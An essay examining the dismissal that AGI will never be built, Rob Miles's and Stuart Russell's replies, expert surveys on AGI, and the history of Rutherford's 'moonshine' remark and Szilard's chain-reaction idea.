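# The objection "we'll never actually build AGI" and Rob Miles's rebuttal

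## What does "we'll never build AGI" mean, and who has said it?

"We'll never actually build AGI" is one way to dismiss concern about advanced AI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do all the intellectual work people can do, at least as well as they do it. People who raise the objection believe that no such machine will ever exist, so nobody needs to study how one might go wrong.

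Superintelligence is AI that is far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, so an AGI could fall well short of it. AI safety is research on keeping AI systems, especially very capable ones, from causing serious harm. Much of it concerns alignment. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of the field, counts a system as aligned if it behaves according to the values of some particular entity, such as one person, an institution or all of humanity.

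Rob Miles is a science communicator and, according to Shapira in *Rob Miles, Top AI Safety Educator*, the most popular teacher of AI safety on YouTube. He answers this objection first in his 2020 video "10 Reasons to Ignore AI Safety". He adapted his list of reasons from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who founded the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence at the University of California, Berkeley.

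### Four claims in one sentence

People who say "never" can mean different things. Some mean that AGI is impossible in principle, that no machine of any design could do what a human mind does. A few of them offer a mathematical proof. Kevin Kelly (2017), the founding editor of *Wired*, made a related argument about superintelligence. Kelly argued that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is meaningless, and on that view there is nothing definite for anyone to build. Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019), replied that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people, so by Kelly's reasoning people are not smarter than chimpanzees, yet this does little to protect chimpanzees from people. Kelly's argument also doesn't rule out AGI, because a machine that matched people on every dimension would qualify.

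A weaker claim is that AGI is possible, since evolution produced general intelligence, but that human engineers will never manage to build it. Margaret Boden (2017), a cognitive scientist, seemed to be saying this when she called AGI "simply too difficult to master". She then allowed that it might arrive one day, but not in the foreseeable future. A lot of casual talk about AGI shifts in the same way, from saying it will never happen to saying it is a long way off.

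Others mean that the present approach, training large neural networks with more and more data and computing power, will not lead to AGI. Someone can believe that and still expect AGI within ten years by another route.

Governments and companies might also choose not to build AGI, even if it were feasible or close. Russell gave a precedent for such restraint in *Provably Beneficial AI*, a set of conference slides from January 2017: "we don't genetically engineer humans". He was answering a different dismissal, that nobody can control research, but the example fits.

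Supporters of the timing objection grant that AGI is possible but say it is too distant to worry about now. This differs from the claim that we'll never build AGI, which one working system would refute, whatever the date. The timing objection depends on how long AGI will take to arrive compared with how long it takes to prepare. Russell illustrates this with an asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069. Nobody would wait until 2068 to start work, because nobody could say in advance how long the work would take.

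If AGI is impossible in principle, or if people will never manage to build it, then preparing for it is a waste of time. That would make much of AI safety work unnecessary, but not all of it, since systems well short of AGI can do serious harm. *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) summarises the latest report from AI100, a Stanford project that reviews the state of AI every five years. The report's main findings include that cybersecurity has become a major area of risk and that military AI is now a transformative force in active conflicts.

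The claim that current methods won't produce AGI doesn't justify ignoring AI safety, because a later method still could. At most, it implies that AGI will take longer to arrive, which is the timing objection. The claim that people will choose not to build AGI requires every country and company with the means to build it to refrain indefinitely. People would presumably make that choice because they had examined the dangers and found them too great, so anyone who ignores AI safety on these grounds is relying on others not to ignore it.

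### How Russell's list grew

In November 2014 Russell contributed a short reply, "Of Myths and Moonshine", to a discussion on the website Edge.org. He cited two events from 1933. On 11 September the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as moonshine, and on 12 September, by the historian Richard Rhodes's account, Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Russell was answering the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who had suggested that centuries might pass between an expert calling something impossible and the breakthrough. Russell replied that it can be a matter of hours. Miles later used the anecdote against "never", though Russell had told it partly to answer "not for centuries". Russell also said that none of this proved AI would be the end of the world.

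Russell used the story again in a late 2016 article with the political scientist Allan Dafoe, and in the slides of January 2017. Under the heading "Reasons not to pay attention", the slides list ten dismissals, each with a reply of a line or two. His reply to the first, "It'll never happen", is the longest. He quotes Rutherford's "moonshine" speech of 11 September 1933 and states that Szilard invented the neutron-induced chain reaction the next day.

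*Human Compatible*, Russell's 2019 book, works through the dismissals in its sixth chapter. The magazine article that Russell drew from the book attributes several of them to specific people. Andrew Ng, a prominent machine-learning researcher, compared the worry to fretting about overpopulation on Mars. Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, likened Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking to weavers throwing their shoes into the looms. Yann LeCun, then director of AI research at Facebook, said that AIs would have no instinct for self-preservation unless people built one in. In Russell's experience, AI researchers most often responded that we can always switch the machine off, not that AGI will never be built.

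Miles's video followed in 2020. *10 reasons to ignore AI safety*, an undated post on the Artificial Intelligence Blog, has the same title as the video and credits its ten reasons to Russell. Miles's name does not appear in it, but the ten are probably his versions. Set against the slides they look like this:

| Russell's slides, 2017 | *10 reasons to ignore AI safety* |
|---|---|
| 1. "It'll never happen" | 1. "We will never make AGI" |
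| 2. It's too soon to worry | 2. Same |
| 3. It's like overpopulation on Mars | 3. Same |
| 4. Leave out explicit goals | 5. Same |
| 5. Humans and AIs will work in teams | 6. Same |
| 6. You can't control research | 7. Same, about AGI research |
| 7. "You're just Luddites/anti-AI" | 8. You're against AI because you don't understand it |
| 8. We can just switch it off | 9. Same |
| 9. Leave out "human" goals like self-preservation | 4. AGI won't have bad goals unless humans put them in |
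| 10. Mentioning risks might be bad for funding | 10. Talking about risks is bad for business |

The new version has the same items, but one has moved up five places, which puts the two dismissals about goals next to each other. More important here, the first line has changed from "It'll never happen" to "We will never make AGI." "It" could mean human-level AI, superintelligence, or the disaster Russell had described in the previous slides. The new wording refers only to AGI, so a reader can check the claim.

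### Who has held the flat denial

AI researchers who say "never" and mean it are surprisingly hard to find. Russell's example is a sentence in *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016), the first report from Stanford's AI100 project. The panel of seventeen, chaired by the computer scientist Peter Stone, wrote in the overview that, unlike in films, there is "no race of superhuman robots on the horizon or probably even possible". Russell knew of no serious AI researchers who had publicly taken this view before, and complained that the panel gave no argument for it.

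The AI100 panel's sentence blurs a claim about timing ("on the horizon") with a claim about principle ("possible"), and puts "probably" in front of the second. Because the sentence is about superhuman robots, a reader could agree with all of it and still expect AGI. Elsewhere in the report the panel kept to the near term. They found no cause for concern that AI was an "imminent" threat, and thought machines with long-term goals and intent of their own were unlikely "in the near future". They were studying eight areas of life in a typical North American city up to 2030, so the remark about what is possible at all was well outside their subject.

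Two years later, Grosz and Stone (2018), who had run the project, sounded more careful. In *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence*, they wrote that a general-purpose AI "remains science fiction" and that generalised intelligence was "much further from realization" than the specialised kind, though neither phrase rules it out. The third AI100 report, of 2026, comes from a different panel and has a different tone. Smith lists twelve takeaways, including that risks "once seen as pure science fiction" are now emerging and that AI is transforming mathematics and software development, fields that people had believed to be beyond its reach. The panel adds that few people had predicted even five years earlier where AI would be. The list doesn't include a verdict on whether superhuman machines are possible.

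Brooks and Etzioni both sat on the 2016 panel, and Etzioni had already collected some evidence on the question. In March 2016, about six months before the report came out, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) sent a one-question survey on his behalf to 193 of its fellows, who have a long record of significant contributions to the field. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, Etzioni quoted the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and asked when "we" would achieve it. Eighty fellows (41%) replied. None chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years, and 25% chose "never".

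That 25% is twenty people. It may be the best count of flat denial among senior AI researchers at the time, but it has limits. The 113 fellows who did not reply could have leaned either way. The question was about superintelligence, so some of the twenty may have thought AGI achievable. Etzioni also offered only one "never" option, which respondents could have chosen because they thought superintelligence was impossible, thought it was too hard for people to build, or expected governments to forbid it.

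Etzioni published the results in *MIT Technology Review* that September as evidence that few experts saw AI as a threat to humanity. Dafoe and Russell, in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, objected that he had not asked about threats. Bostrom had asked about them in a survey of the hundred most cited AI researchers, and more than half of those who answered gave at least a 15% chance that the effect of human-level AI would be bad or catastrophic. Etzioni had treated anything more than 25 years away as "beyond the foreseeable horizon", so in effect he counted the 92.5% who answered either "more than 25 years" or "never" as unworried. Russell had answered "more than 25 years" and was surprised to find his answer used in this way.

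Dafoe and Russell suggested that the headline could just as well have been that 75% of experts think superintelligence is inevitable. That slightly overstates the result, because the fellows picked a date without saying how confident they were, but three in four of those who replied did expect superintelligence at some point. In the same month, a panel that included Etzioni told the public that superhuman robots were probably not possible. In a response of 2 November 2016, Etzioni apologised for having quoted an anonymous fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, but said that differences of substance remained and that "time will tell".

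Someone can have little concern about AI without believing that AGI will never be built. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, with LeCun, who puts it at effectively zero. In the remark that Russell quotes, LeCun's reason is about what AIs will want, not whether anyone will build them.

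In March 2025, AAAI (2025) published a panel report on the future of AI research, along with a survey of 475 researchers that is often cited in arguments about whether AGI will ever exist. According to TechSpot, 76% of them thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling up current AI would lead to AGI. That is roughly 360 people, far more than Etzioni's twenty, but they were asked about current methods. A respondent who expected a new technique to produce AGI in 2035 would have ticked "very unlikely" along with one who expected AGI never to arrive. The figure therefore doesn't measure how many researchers think AGI will never be built, and comparing it with the 25% from 2016 doesn't show a trend.

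The same survey also bears on whether the field will choose to build AGI. According to van der Weij, 77% of respondents put designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit ahead of pursuing AGI directly, and 23% put AGI first. This may not mean that the field will hold back, because 67% of the respondents were academics and only 19% worked in companies, which build most of the largest systems.

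What counts as "current approaches" also changes over time. The AAAI researchers were judging the methods of early 2025 or before. According to Smith's summary of the third AI100 report, by November 2026 scaling was running into limits on data and computing power, and leading work had shifted towards reasoning and giving trained models more computation while they work on a problem. A researcher who doubted in 2025 that scaling alone would be enough may have been right, but would still need to consider the newer methods before drawing conclusions about AGI.

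## How does Rob Miles answer it, and does the answer hold?

Most of Miles's case against "never" comes from Russell. Miles argues that AI researchers spent decades insisting that AGI was possible, so it is odd for some of them to deny it now. Anyone who works towards a goal while promising never to reach it is asking everyone else to trust that they will fail. Eminent scientists have also wrongly called things impossible before. He concludes that nobody can rule AGI out, even if it is a long way off, and that people will build it sooner or later if they keep improving the technology.

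Of these steps, only the Rutherford story appears in Russell's slides. The complaint about inconsistency and the image of a driver who promises to fail come from Russell's 2019 writing. "Sooner or later" is Miles's own phrase. He called advanced AI "pretty likely on the way, sooner or later" in Clearer Thinking's *AI Safety and Solutions* (2021), a podcast interview from the year after the video. The replies in *10 reasons to ignore AI safety* come from GPT-4, not from Russell or Miles, and the reply to "never" is little more than the point that AGI is hard to predict.

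### Researchers who deny their own goal

AI researchers did have to defend the possibility of AGI for a long time. Alan Turing answered a list of objections in 1950. The philosopher Robert Hanna offers ten arguments of his own against "strong AI", which he defines as including the claim that digital machines could match everything human intelligence does and then surpass it. He starts with the arguments that two other philosophers, Hubert Dreyfus and John Searle, developed from the 1960s to the 1980s. The people building the machines mostly disagreed with Dreyfus and Searle.

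Because of that history, the AI100 panel's remark about superhuman robots surprised Russell. He compared it to leading cancer biologists announcing that they had been fooling everyone and had always known there would never be a cure. He suspected that the panel made the remark mainly out of "tribalism", an instinct to unite against anything that looks like an attack on AI. He thought it was a strange way to defend the field, since it amounts to saying that AI will never succeed.

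The comparison is good, but the cancer biologists in it could be right. If today's researchers contradict earlier ones, one group is mistaken, but the contradiction doesn't show which. It also isn't clear that anyone on the panel had changed their mind. Many AI researchers work on speech recognition or route planning and have never promised general intelligence, just as a biologist can study one kind of tumour without promising to cure all cancer. The charge of inconsistency also doesn't apply to Dreyfus, who was always a sceptic.

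"Tribalism" has a different weakness, because people with bad motives are sometimes right. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, relied much more heavily on this kind of explanation. He lists "Superintelligence is Impossible" among the technical objections to worrying about AI, but he first gives reasons people might hold such objections: they lack expertise, they haven't read the literature, or their careers and stock options depend on AI going ahead. He adds researcher Seth Baum's suggestion that superintelligence threatens people's sense of their own worth. All of this could be true of someone whose view is correct. The other side has motives too, since a company raising money gains if investors think AGI is close, and a safety researcher's job depends on there being a danger.

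Still, Russell can defend speculating about the AI100 panel's motives. The panel gave no argument, so anyone who accepted the sentence was relying on the panel's word. Motives matter when judging how far to trust someone's word, even though they are irrelevant to a proof. Russell also pointed out the lack of evidence before he speculated about why the panel made the claim.

Miles's claim that serious AI researchers had never said such a thing before holds up against the nearest precedent Yampolskiy gives. In 2009 an AAAI panel expressed "overall skepticism" about large-scale loss of control and about an intelligence explosion, in which computers design ever more intelligent computers. Doubting either is not the same as denying that machines could reach human level.

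### The bus and the cliff

The bus analogy comes from Russell (2019), who wrote in the *New York Times* about sceptics within AI who want to carry on as usual because they think superintelligent machines will never arrive. He compared them to a bus driver, with all of humanity as passengers, who admits to driving towards a cliff as fast as possible but promises that the bus will run out of fuel first. A shorter version in an NZ Herald interview leaves out the fuel: the bus is going fast towards the cliff and nobody plans to stop. In some retellings the bus breaks down instead of running out of fuel, but the point is the same.

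This is a strong argument about responsibility. The driver keeps pressing the accelerator while predicting that he will fail at what he is trying to do, instead of giving a reason to think the trip is safe. An AI company would be in the same position if it told investors it will build AGI and told the public not to worry because AGI is impossible. The public could fairly ask which statement the company believes.

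However, the analogy works only if AGI is both dangerous and possible. Someone who thinks AGI would be harmless won't see a cliff ahead, and needs a separate argument about danger. If AGI is impossible in principle, the road never reaches the edge, and the driver is wrong only about where it leads. The analogy also has no force against people who aren't trying to build AGI, such as a philosopher who says it will never happen, because they aren't driving the bus.

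A defender of the analogy can accept all of this, because the driver's promise is still a bad reason to stay calm. Even without proof that there is enough fuel to reach the cliff, the passengers need to know how sure the driver is that there isn't, and how he knows. Russell ends the passage by saying he would rather not take the risk.

Russell's proposal is less drastic than braking, the response his cliff image suggests. He proposed changing how people design AI, so that machines are uncertain about what humans want and therefore accept correction. He thought the research could take a decade, and he feared that if it failed, people would face the choice of giving up AI research and its benefits.

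### Newcomb, Kelvin and the flying machine

"Betting against human ingenuity is foolhardy," Russell wrote in *Human Compatible*, as quoted in The Human Journey's short notice of the book. His evidence is Rutherford, whose case needs a closer look. The other example people usually cite is powered flight, and they usually name the astronomer Simon Newcomb and the physicist Lord Kelvin.

Newcomb was more careful than his reputation suggests. In *The Independent* on 22 October 1903, he only asked whether flight might be one of the problems "with which man can never cope". In the same article he thought it quite likely that the twentieth century would reveal natural forces that could carry people between continents faster than a bird. He doubted whether anyone could make a successful flying machine from the steel, cloth and wire then available, driven by electricity or steam. Eight weeks later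 the Wright brothers flew one made of wood, cloth and wire, with a petrol engine, which Newcomb had not listed as a power source. He was wrong about what engineers could do with the materials of 1903.

Kelvin fits the legend better. The line most often attributed to him, that heavier-than-air flying machines are impossible, usually appears with the date 1895 and no source. But in December 1896 he declined to join the Aeronautical Society, writing that he had "not the smallest molecule of faith in aerial navigation other than ballooning". In a 1902 newspaper interview he said flatly that no aeroplane would ever be practically successful, and he was proved wrong within two years.

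Neither man built aircraft. Wilbur Wright, who did, later admitted that in 1901 he had told his brother men would not fly for fifty years. He was badly wrong about the date, but he kept building gliders.

These stories show that a great scientist can be wrong to call something impossible, but they don't show how often this happens, because people remember the failed verdicts and forget the rest. In 1775 the Paris Academy of Sciences announced that it would no longer examine designs for perpetual motion machines or attempts to square the circle (to construct a square with exactly the area of a given circle, using only a straightedge and compass). It was right both times. Physicists later established that energy is conserved, and in 1882 Ferdinand von Lindemann proved that squaring the circle is impossible. Lists of famous predictions leave out successes like these, so they make expert dismissals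 look less reliable than they are.

Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* of *Human Compatible* opens with a rule that comes close to this point. The science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke's first law is that a distinguished but elderly scientist who says something is possible is almost certainly right, and one who says it is impossible is very probably wrong. The reviewer, who admits to being "only half-joking", applies the law to Russell, who was 58 and thinks superintelligence is possible.

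The best answer to the selection problem is to ask what each verdict is based on. A law of physics rules out perpetual motion, and a proof rules out squaring the circle. Newcomb extrapolated from the engineering he knew, and Kelvin from his lack of faith in the trials he had heard about. The AI100 panel cited no law or proof, so its verdict is closer to Kelvin's than to the Academy's. The panel could still be right, but the Academy's good record is not a reason to trust the panel.

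### What an expert's "impossible" is worth

An example with invented numbers illustrates the selection problem. Suppose that of 1,000 technologies whose feasibility people doubt, 200 are possible and 800 are not. Experts wrongly dismiss 30% of the possible ones (60 technologies) and correctly dismiss 95% of the impossible ones (760). Of the 820 technologies they dismiss, 60 are possible, so a dismissed technology has about a 7% chance of being possible.

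Lists of failed predictions come entirely from the 60, so a reader who sees a dozen genuine examples learns nothing about the 760.

The general formula is Bayes' theorem. If *p* is the share of doubted technologies that are possible, *a* the share of possible ones that experts dismiss, and *b* the share of impossible ones that they dismiss, the chance that a dismissed technology is possible is *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*). The result depends heavily on what goes in:

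| Doubted technologies that are possible (*p*) | Possible ones dismissed (*a*) | Impossible ones dismissed (*b*) | Chance that a dismissed one is possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30% | 95% | 7% |
| 5% | 30% | 95% | 2% |
| 50% | 30% | 95% | 24% |
| 20% | 5% | 95% | 1% |
| 20% | 60% | 95% | 14% |
| 20% | 95% | 95% | 20% |

In the last row, experts dismiss possible and impossible technologies at the same rate, so their verdict carries no information and the answer stays at the initial 20%. The row with 5% in the second column is closer to cases where experts can point to a law of nature, because they then make far fewer false dismissals. With the first row's figures for the experts, Clarke's "very probably wrong" would hold only if more than 76% of all doubted technologies were possible, which seems too high.

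The sceptic is partly right, because on most of these assumptions, what experts call impossible usually is. But the 7% chance applies to a technology that experts have dismissed, and AI researchers as a group have not dismissed AGI. Even on superintelligence, only a quarter of the fellows who answered Etzioni said "never", so it is unfair to quote the AI100 sentence as the field's view.

Seven per cent is also a lot when the possible harm is very large. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there is a 7% chance that AGI is possible, a 50% chance that people build it if it is, and a 10% chance that it causes a global catastrophe if they do. Multiplied together, these give a 0.35% chance of catastrophe, or about 1 in 290. With the other two numbers unchanged, someone willing to ignore only risks below 1 in 10,000 would have to be 99.8% sure that AGI was impossible, and the experts' dismissal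 in the example provides only 93%.

One objection is that this reasoning seems to justify worrying about any tiny probability if the imagined disaster is big enough, including the probability that a perpetual motion machine will explode. But the calculation has a cut-off, and the probability of that explosion is well below it.

How much certainty a person needs also depends on what they are asked to do. Slate Star Codex reproduces the quotation that closes Russell's chapter on the debate. In it, both "skeptics" and "believers" want roughly the same thing: no panic, no ban on AI research, and "a couple of bright people" working on the early stages of the problem. A chance of 1 in 290 easily justifies that. Halting AI research worldwide would mean giving up far more, and someone who argued for it would need better evidence than an expert having wrongly said "never".

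### Not ruled out, and sooner or later

"You can't rule it out" is a weak argument on its own. Slate Star Codex praises Russell for common sense, and illustrates common sense with people who disbelieve in the Loch Ness monster because they see no evidence for it, without feeling they must disprove it first. A sceptic could say the same about AGI. But Russell isn't asking anyone to believe that AGI will come, only not to stake everything on its never coming. There is also evidence for AGI of a kind that the monster lacks, beginning with the human brain.

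The claim that people will build AGI sooner or later, unless something destroys them first, is much bolder than Miles's "pretty likely" in the Clearer Thinking interview. It is also bolder than the reviewer's summary of Russell's case, that AIs will at some point become smarter than humans "if technology keeps advancing".

Some mathematics supports the bold version. If the chance of someone building AGI is the same each year until it is built, and is above zero, the chance that it will have been built approaches 100% over time. At 1% a year (another invented figure), it would be 63% after 100 years and 95% after 300.

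But this argument only works if the yearly chance of building AGI doesn't fall too quickly. If the chance started at 1% a year and halved every decade, because each advance cost more than the last or because governments tightened the rules, the total would never exceed about 18%, however long people kept trying. If AGI is impossible, the chance is zero every year. "Sooner or later" therefore can't prove that AGI is possible, because it assumes that it is.

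In the Clearer Thinking interview, Miles based his case for safety research on weaker claims. He argued that AI systems would become more capable and take on more responsibility, and that nobody had a convincing technical argument that these systems would reliably do what people want.

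## Did Szilard really prove Rutherford wrong the next day?

As Russell and Miles tell it, Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his time, made his "moonshine" speech on 11 September 1933, and the next day Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Berlin that spring, thought of the chain reaction, in which each reaction releases particles that set off further reactions. In *Human Compatible*, Russell treats the problem as essentially solved in less than a day.

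The speech and the idea are both real. The one-day gap is doubtful, though, and Szilard was a long way from a solution.

### What Rutherford said

Rutherford spoke in Leicester, at the annual meeting of the British Association for the Advancement of Science. The versions of his remarks that people quote come from journalists and a biographer, and they don't match.

The blog post *Moonshine in Rutherford's brain* (2011) reproduces the report in *The Times*, in which Rutherford calls splitting atoms "a very poor and inefficient way of producing energy" and says that anyone who looked for a source of power there was talking moonshine. Today in Science History's *Moonshine Quotes* credits *The Times* with a different wording, "a very poor kind of thing", but also cites the *New York Herald Tribune*, so the two papers may have got mixed up. The report in *Nature*, *Atomic Transmutation* (1933),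 has the shortest version, that hopes of power from this source were "the merest moonshine".

The *New York Times* printed a more careful sentence, which *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) quotes. In it, Rutherford applies the word "moonshine" to anyone who thinks we can use atomic energy "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge". Two days after the speech, the Otago Daily Times' *Splitting of the Atom* (1933) left out this limit and told readers in New Zealand, where Rutherford was born, that experiments had proved such hopes to be moonshine.

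In A. S. Eve's 1939 biography, Rutherford goes further, saying that we cannot control atomic energy to any commercially useful extent and adding, "I believe we are not likely ever to be able to do so."

Rutherford could have said all of this in one speech. But the *New York Times* sentence correctly describes the situation in 1933, while Eve's is a forecast that turned out to be false. Anyone who wants to cite Rutherford against the claim that we'll never build AGI therefore needs Eve's version, which says only "not likely" and doesn't contain the word "moonshine".

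### Why a proton beam could not produce power

Rutherford had in mind the machine that John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton used in his Cambridge laboratory in 1932 to fire protons at lithium. When a proton entered a lithium nucleus, the nucleus split into two helium nuclei and released about 17 million electronvolts. (An electronvolt is the energy a proton gains in crossing a gap of one volt.) A proton accelerated through a million volts carries a million electronvolts, so each hit released about 17 times the energy the proton carried.

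Almost every proton missed, because a nucleus is about 10,000 times smaller than its atom and repels protons, which are also positively charged. Badash and colleagues give the success rate as one proton in 100 million. Accelerating 100 million protons to a million electronvolts each took 100 trillion electronvolts, and the one hit released 17 million, about one six-millionth of the energy put in.

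The New York Times' *Atom Torn Apart, Yielding 60% More Energy Than Used* (1932) reported a better success rate, one in 10 million, but at that rate the process still used almost 600,000 times as much energy as it released. The gain in the headline could apply only to the protons that hit. To break even at a million volts, one proton in 17 would have had to hit, even if the machine wasted no energy.

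Some physicists hoped to close the gap. Ernest Lawrence, who built particle accelerators at Berkeley, responded to Rutherford's speech by calling the problem "purely a matter of marksmanship", but Isidor Rabi of Columbia agreed with Rutherford. In January 1936 Niels Bohr, one of the founders of quantum theory, said that the more physicists learned about nuclear reactions, the more remote the goal seemed. Rutherford was right about beams. But the best-informed people were becoming more pessimistic, and the discovery that proved them wrong came three years later.

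Rutherford was more hopeful about the neutron, an uncharged particle discovered in his laboratory by James Chadwick in 1932. According to *Atomic Transmutation*, he expected it to be a very powerful tool for research. In 1936 he said that slow neutrons opened up new possibilities, if someone could find a way to make them in quantity using little energy. In about 1930 he had told Maurice Hankey, a senior British defence official, that work on transforming nuclei might one day matter to the country's defence.

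The historian John Jenkin argued in 2011 that Rutherford privately took atomic energy seriously. *Moonshine in Rutherford's brain* quotes Jenkin's conclusion that Rutherford's later dismissals were "a quite deliberate policy to disguise and postpone" the prospect of a terrible new weapon. If Jenkin is right, Rutherford didn't believe his own dismissals, so the story isn't about an expert's mistake.

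The evidence for this is thin. Badash and colleagues can't tell whether the talk with Hankey was intuition or idle chatter. They also quote a 1922 letter in which Rutherford told an old friend not to worry about atomic disintegration, since it would have happened long ago if it were feasible, and said he slept soundly. He wrote the letter ten years before the discovery of the neutron, so it doesn't refute Jenkin, but it shows that he was just as dismissive in private. It's more likely that he meant what he said about beams and was unsure about neutrons.

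### Two neutrons for one

Szilard read about the speech in the newspapers. In *Reminiscences* (1968), he recalled thinking it over as he walked around London and getting the answer as he crossed Southampton Row when the traffic light turned green.

A nucleus doesn't repel a neutron, because a neutron has no charge. Suppose some element releases two neutrons whenever it absorbs one. In a small lump, most of them would escape through the surface, but in a big enough lump they would hit two more nuclei and release four neutrons, then eight. An accelerator uses energy to fire every proton, but this reaction would itself supply each new round of neutrons.

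Edward Teller, another Hungarian physicist, said in an interview for Web of Stories that the doubling gives a thousand neutrons after ten steps and a million after twenty. After *n* steps there are 2ⁿ neutrons, and almost exactly as many nuclei have split. The table continues to 80 steps for uranium-235, the form of uranium that splits most easily, assuming no neutrons are lost.

| Steps | Neutrons | Uranium-235 split so far |
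|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | Far too little to weigh |
| 20 | About 1 million | Far too little to weigh |
| 50 | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 0.4 micrograms |
| 70 | 1.2 × 10²¹ | 0.5 grams |
| 80 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 470 grams |

Each split releases about 200 million electronvolts, so 80 steps release about as much energy as 9,000 tonnes of TNT. Nearly all of it comes in the last ten steps. In a bomb, each step takes about a hundred-millionth of a second, so all 80 take less than a millionth of a second.

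It isn't clear when Szilard thought of this. Rhodes puts it on 12 September. The historian Lisa Jardine, in *The man who dreamed of the atom bomb*, says that Szilard told the story in two ways. In one, he had the idea as soon as he read the report in *The Times*. In the other, it came to him after weeks of thinking about the problem in his hotel room and on walks. Jardine prefers the second version and a date in early October, partly because Szilard said that a heavy cold had kept him away from the lecture, but she admits that this is a guess.

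Badash and colleagues describe another event that would favour a later date. Szilard went to see Rutherford with a plan for a chain reaction that used charged particles, and later told Teller that he had been thrown out of the office. They suggest that the rejection may have turned his attention to neutrons. If so, he can hardly have had the neutron idea the day after the speech.

Even a few weeks would be a very short gap, so Russell's argument depends less on the date than on what Szilard had worked out.

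### What Szilard had, and what he lacked

In March 1934 Szilard began applying for British patents. He later assigned the one on chain reactions to the Admiralty, which was the only way to keep it secret, and it remained secret until 1949. The patent described how to draw off the heat and run a turbine, but Szilard didn't know of any element that would work as the fuel.

His main example alternated between carbon and beryllium. A carbon nucleus would absorb a double neutron (two neutrons stuck together, which nobody had observed) and release a single one. A beryllium nucleus would then absorb the single neutron and release a double one. Each reaction would set off exactly one more, so the chain was linear and would still have only one reaction at a time after 80 steps. Each pair of reactions would yield about 3 million electronvolts, a small fraction of the 200 million from splitting one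 uranium nucleus.

Szilard also suggested that beryllium alone might release two neutrons for each one it absorbed. That would give the doubling he wanted, but each reaction would use up about 1.7 million electronvolts instead of producing energy.

This account arguably gives Szilard too little credit. According to the masses published at the time, beryllium should have released energy when it broke up. Szilard recalled that the physicist Hans Bethe later discovered that the published mass of helium was wrong. Double neutrons were also a serious idea, which Rutherford himself had proposed in 1920. In his first application, Szilard had named uranium and thorium as the kind of unstable element that might work, and he had realised that the lump of fuel would need a critical size. Some of what looks like confusion may be ordinary patent drafting, because inventors word their claims broadly to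 keep competitors out.

Szilard reasoned well from the data he had, and some of the errors were other people's, but he still didn't have a reaction that worked. He picked uranium because it gives off alpha particles (helium nuclei), which is not why it splits, and he did not foresee that a nucleus could break into two large pieces. A physicist who read the patent in 1935 would have had good reason to doubt it.

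Szilard knew what he was missing, and wanted to test all 92 known elements to find it. He asked Chaim Weizmann, a chemist and the Zionist leader, for £2,000 to pay for the search. Weizmann tried to raise the money but failed. The search would have included uranium, so it might have led to the discovery of fission, the splitting of a heavy nucleus, years earlier.

It might also have missed fission, as Enrico Fermi did. Fermi's team in Rome bombarded uranium with neutrons in 1934 and split some of the nuclei without realising it. According to Invention & Technology's *The Atom Bomb Part 1*, they had wrapped the uranium in aluminium foil to block its natural radiation, and the foil also stopped the fragments. The chemist Ida Noddack suggested that the nuclei might be breaking apart, but Fermi found this too speculative.

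By 21 December 1938 Szilard had given up, and he wrote to the Admiralty that day asking to withdraw the patent because he couldn't make the process work. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered fission, which was what he needed, in Berlin the next day, according to Anderson's *The Legacy of Fermi and Szilard*.

Szilard heard about fission in January 1939 and cabled the Admiralty to ignore his letter. On 3 March, he and Walter Zinn showed at Columbia that uranium releases neutrons when it splits. Fermi's team ran the first reactor in Chicago on 2 December 1942, and the first atomic bombs exploded in the summer of 1945. Fission was discovered five years after Rutherford's speech, the first reactor ran after nine years, and the first bomb exploded after nearly twelve. Ord (2022) estimates in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* that the American project employed a thousandth of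 the country's population at its peak.

### How good is the analogy?

The story does support one of Russell's points, that a great expert can miss an idea nearly within reach. By September 1933, physicists had known about the neutron for a year and a half, and it had been discovered in Rutherford's own laboratory. Szilard, who had never worked in nuclear physics, saw a use for it that Rutherford had not.

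However, the chain reaction was the easier half of the problem. Ord counts only two people who thought of it before the discovery of fission, Szilard in 1933 and the Soviet physicist Lev Landau in 1934. John Dunning of Columbia may have been a third, since Badash and colleagues quote a 1939 notebook in which he wrote that he had been considering a self-perpetuating neutron reaction since 1932–35. Once news of fission was out, Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer each saw the possibility independently within about a week. Fission had taken physicists and chemists four years to discover. "Essentially solved" is therefore a poor description of September 1933, and a bit generous even for early 1939, when nobody had yet measured the neutrons released by fission.

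It is also a single case, and people remember it because the expert lost.

Releasing atomic energy was a better defined problem than building AGI is. Radioactivity had already shown physicists that atoms held enormous amounts of energy, and by the 1920s they could calculate how much from small differences in mass. In 1922 the chemist Francis Aston said that turning the hydrogen in a pint of water into helium would drive the liner *Mauretania* across the Atlantic and back at full speed. Physicists lacked only a way to release the energy, and Szilard could say exactly what he needed: an element that gives off two neutrons for each one it absorbs. AI researchers don't agree on what AGI still requires, or on how they would recognise the missing piece.

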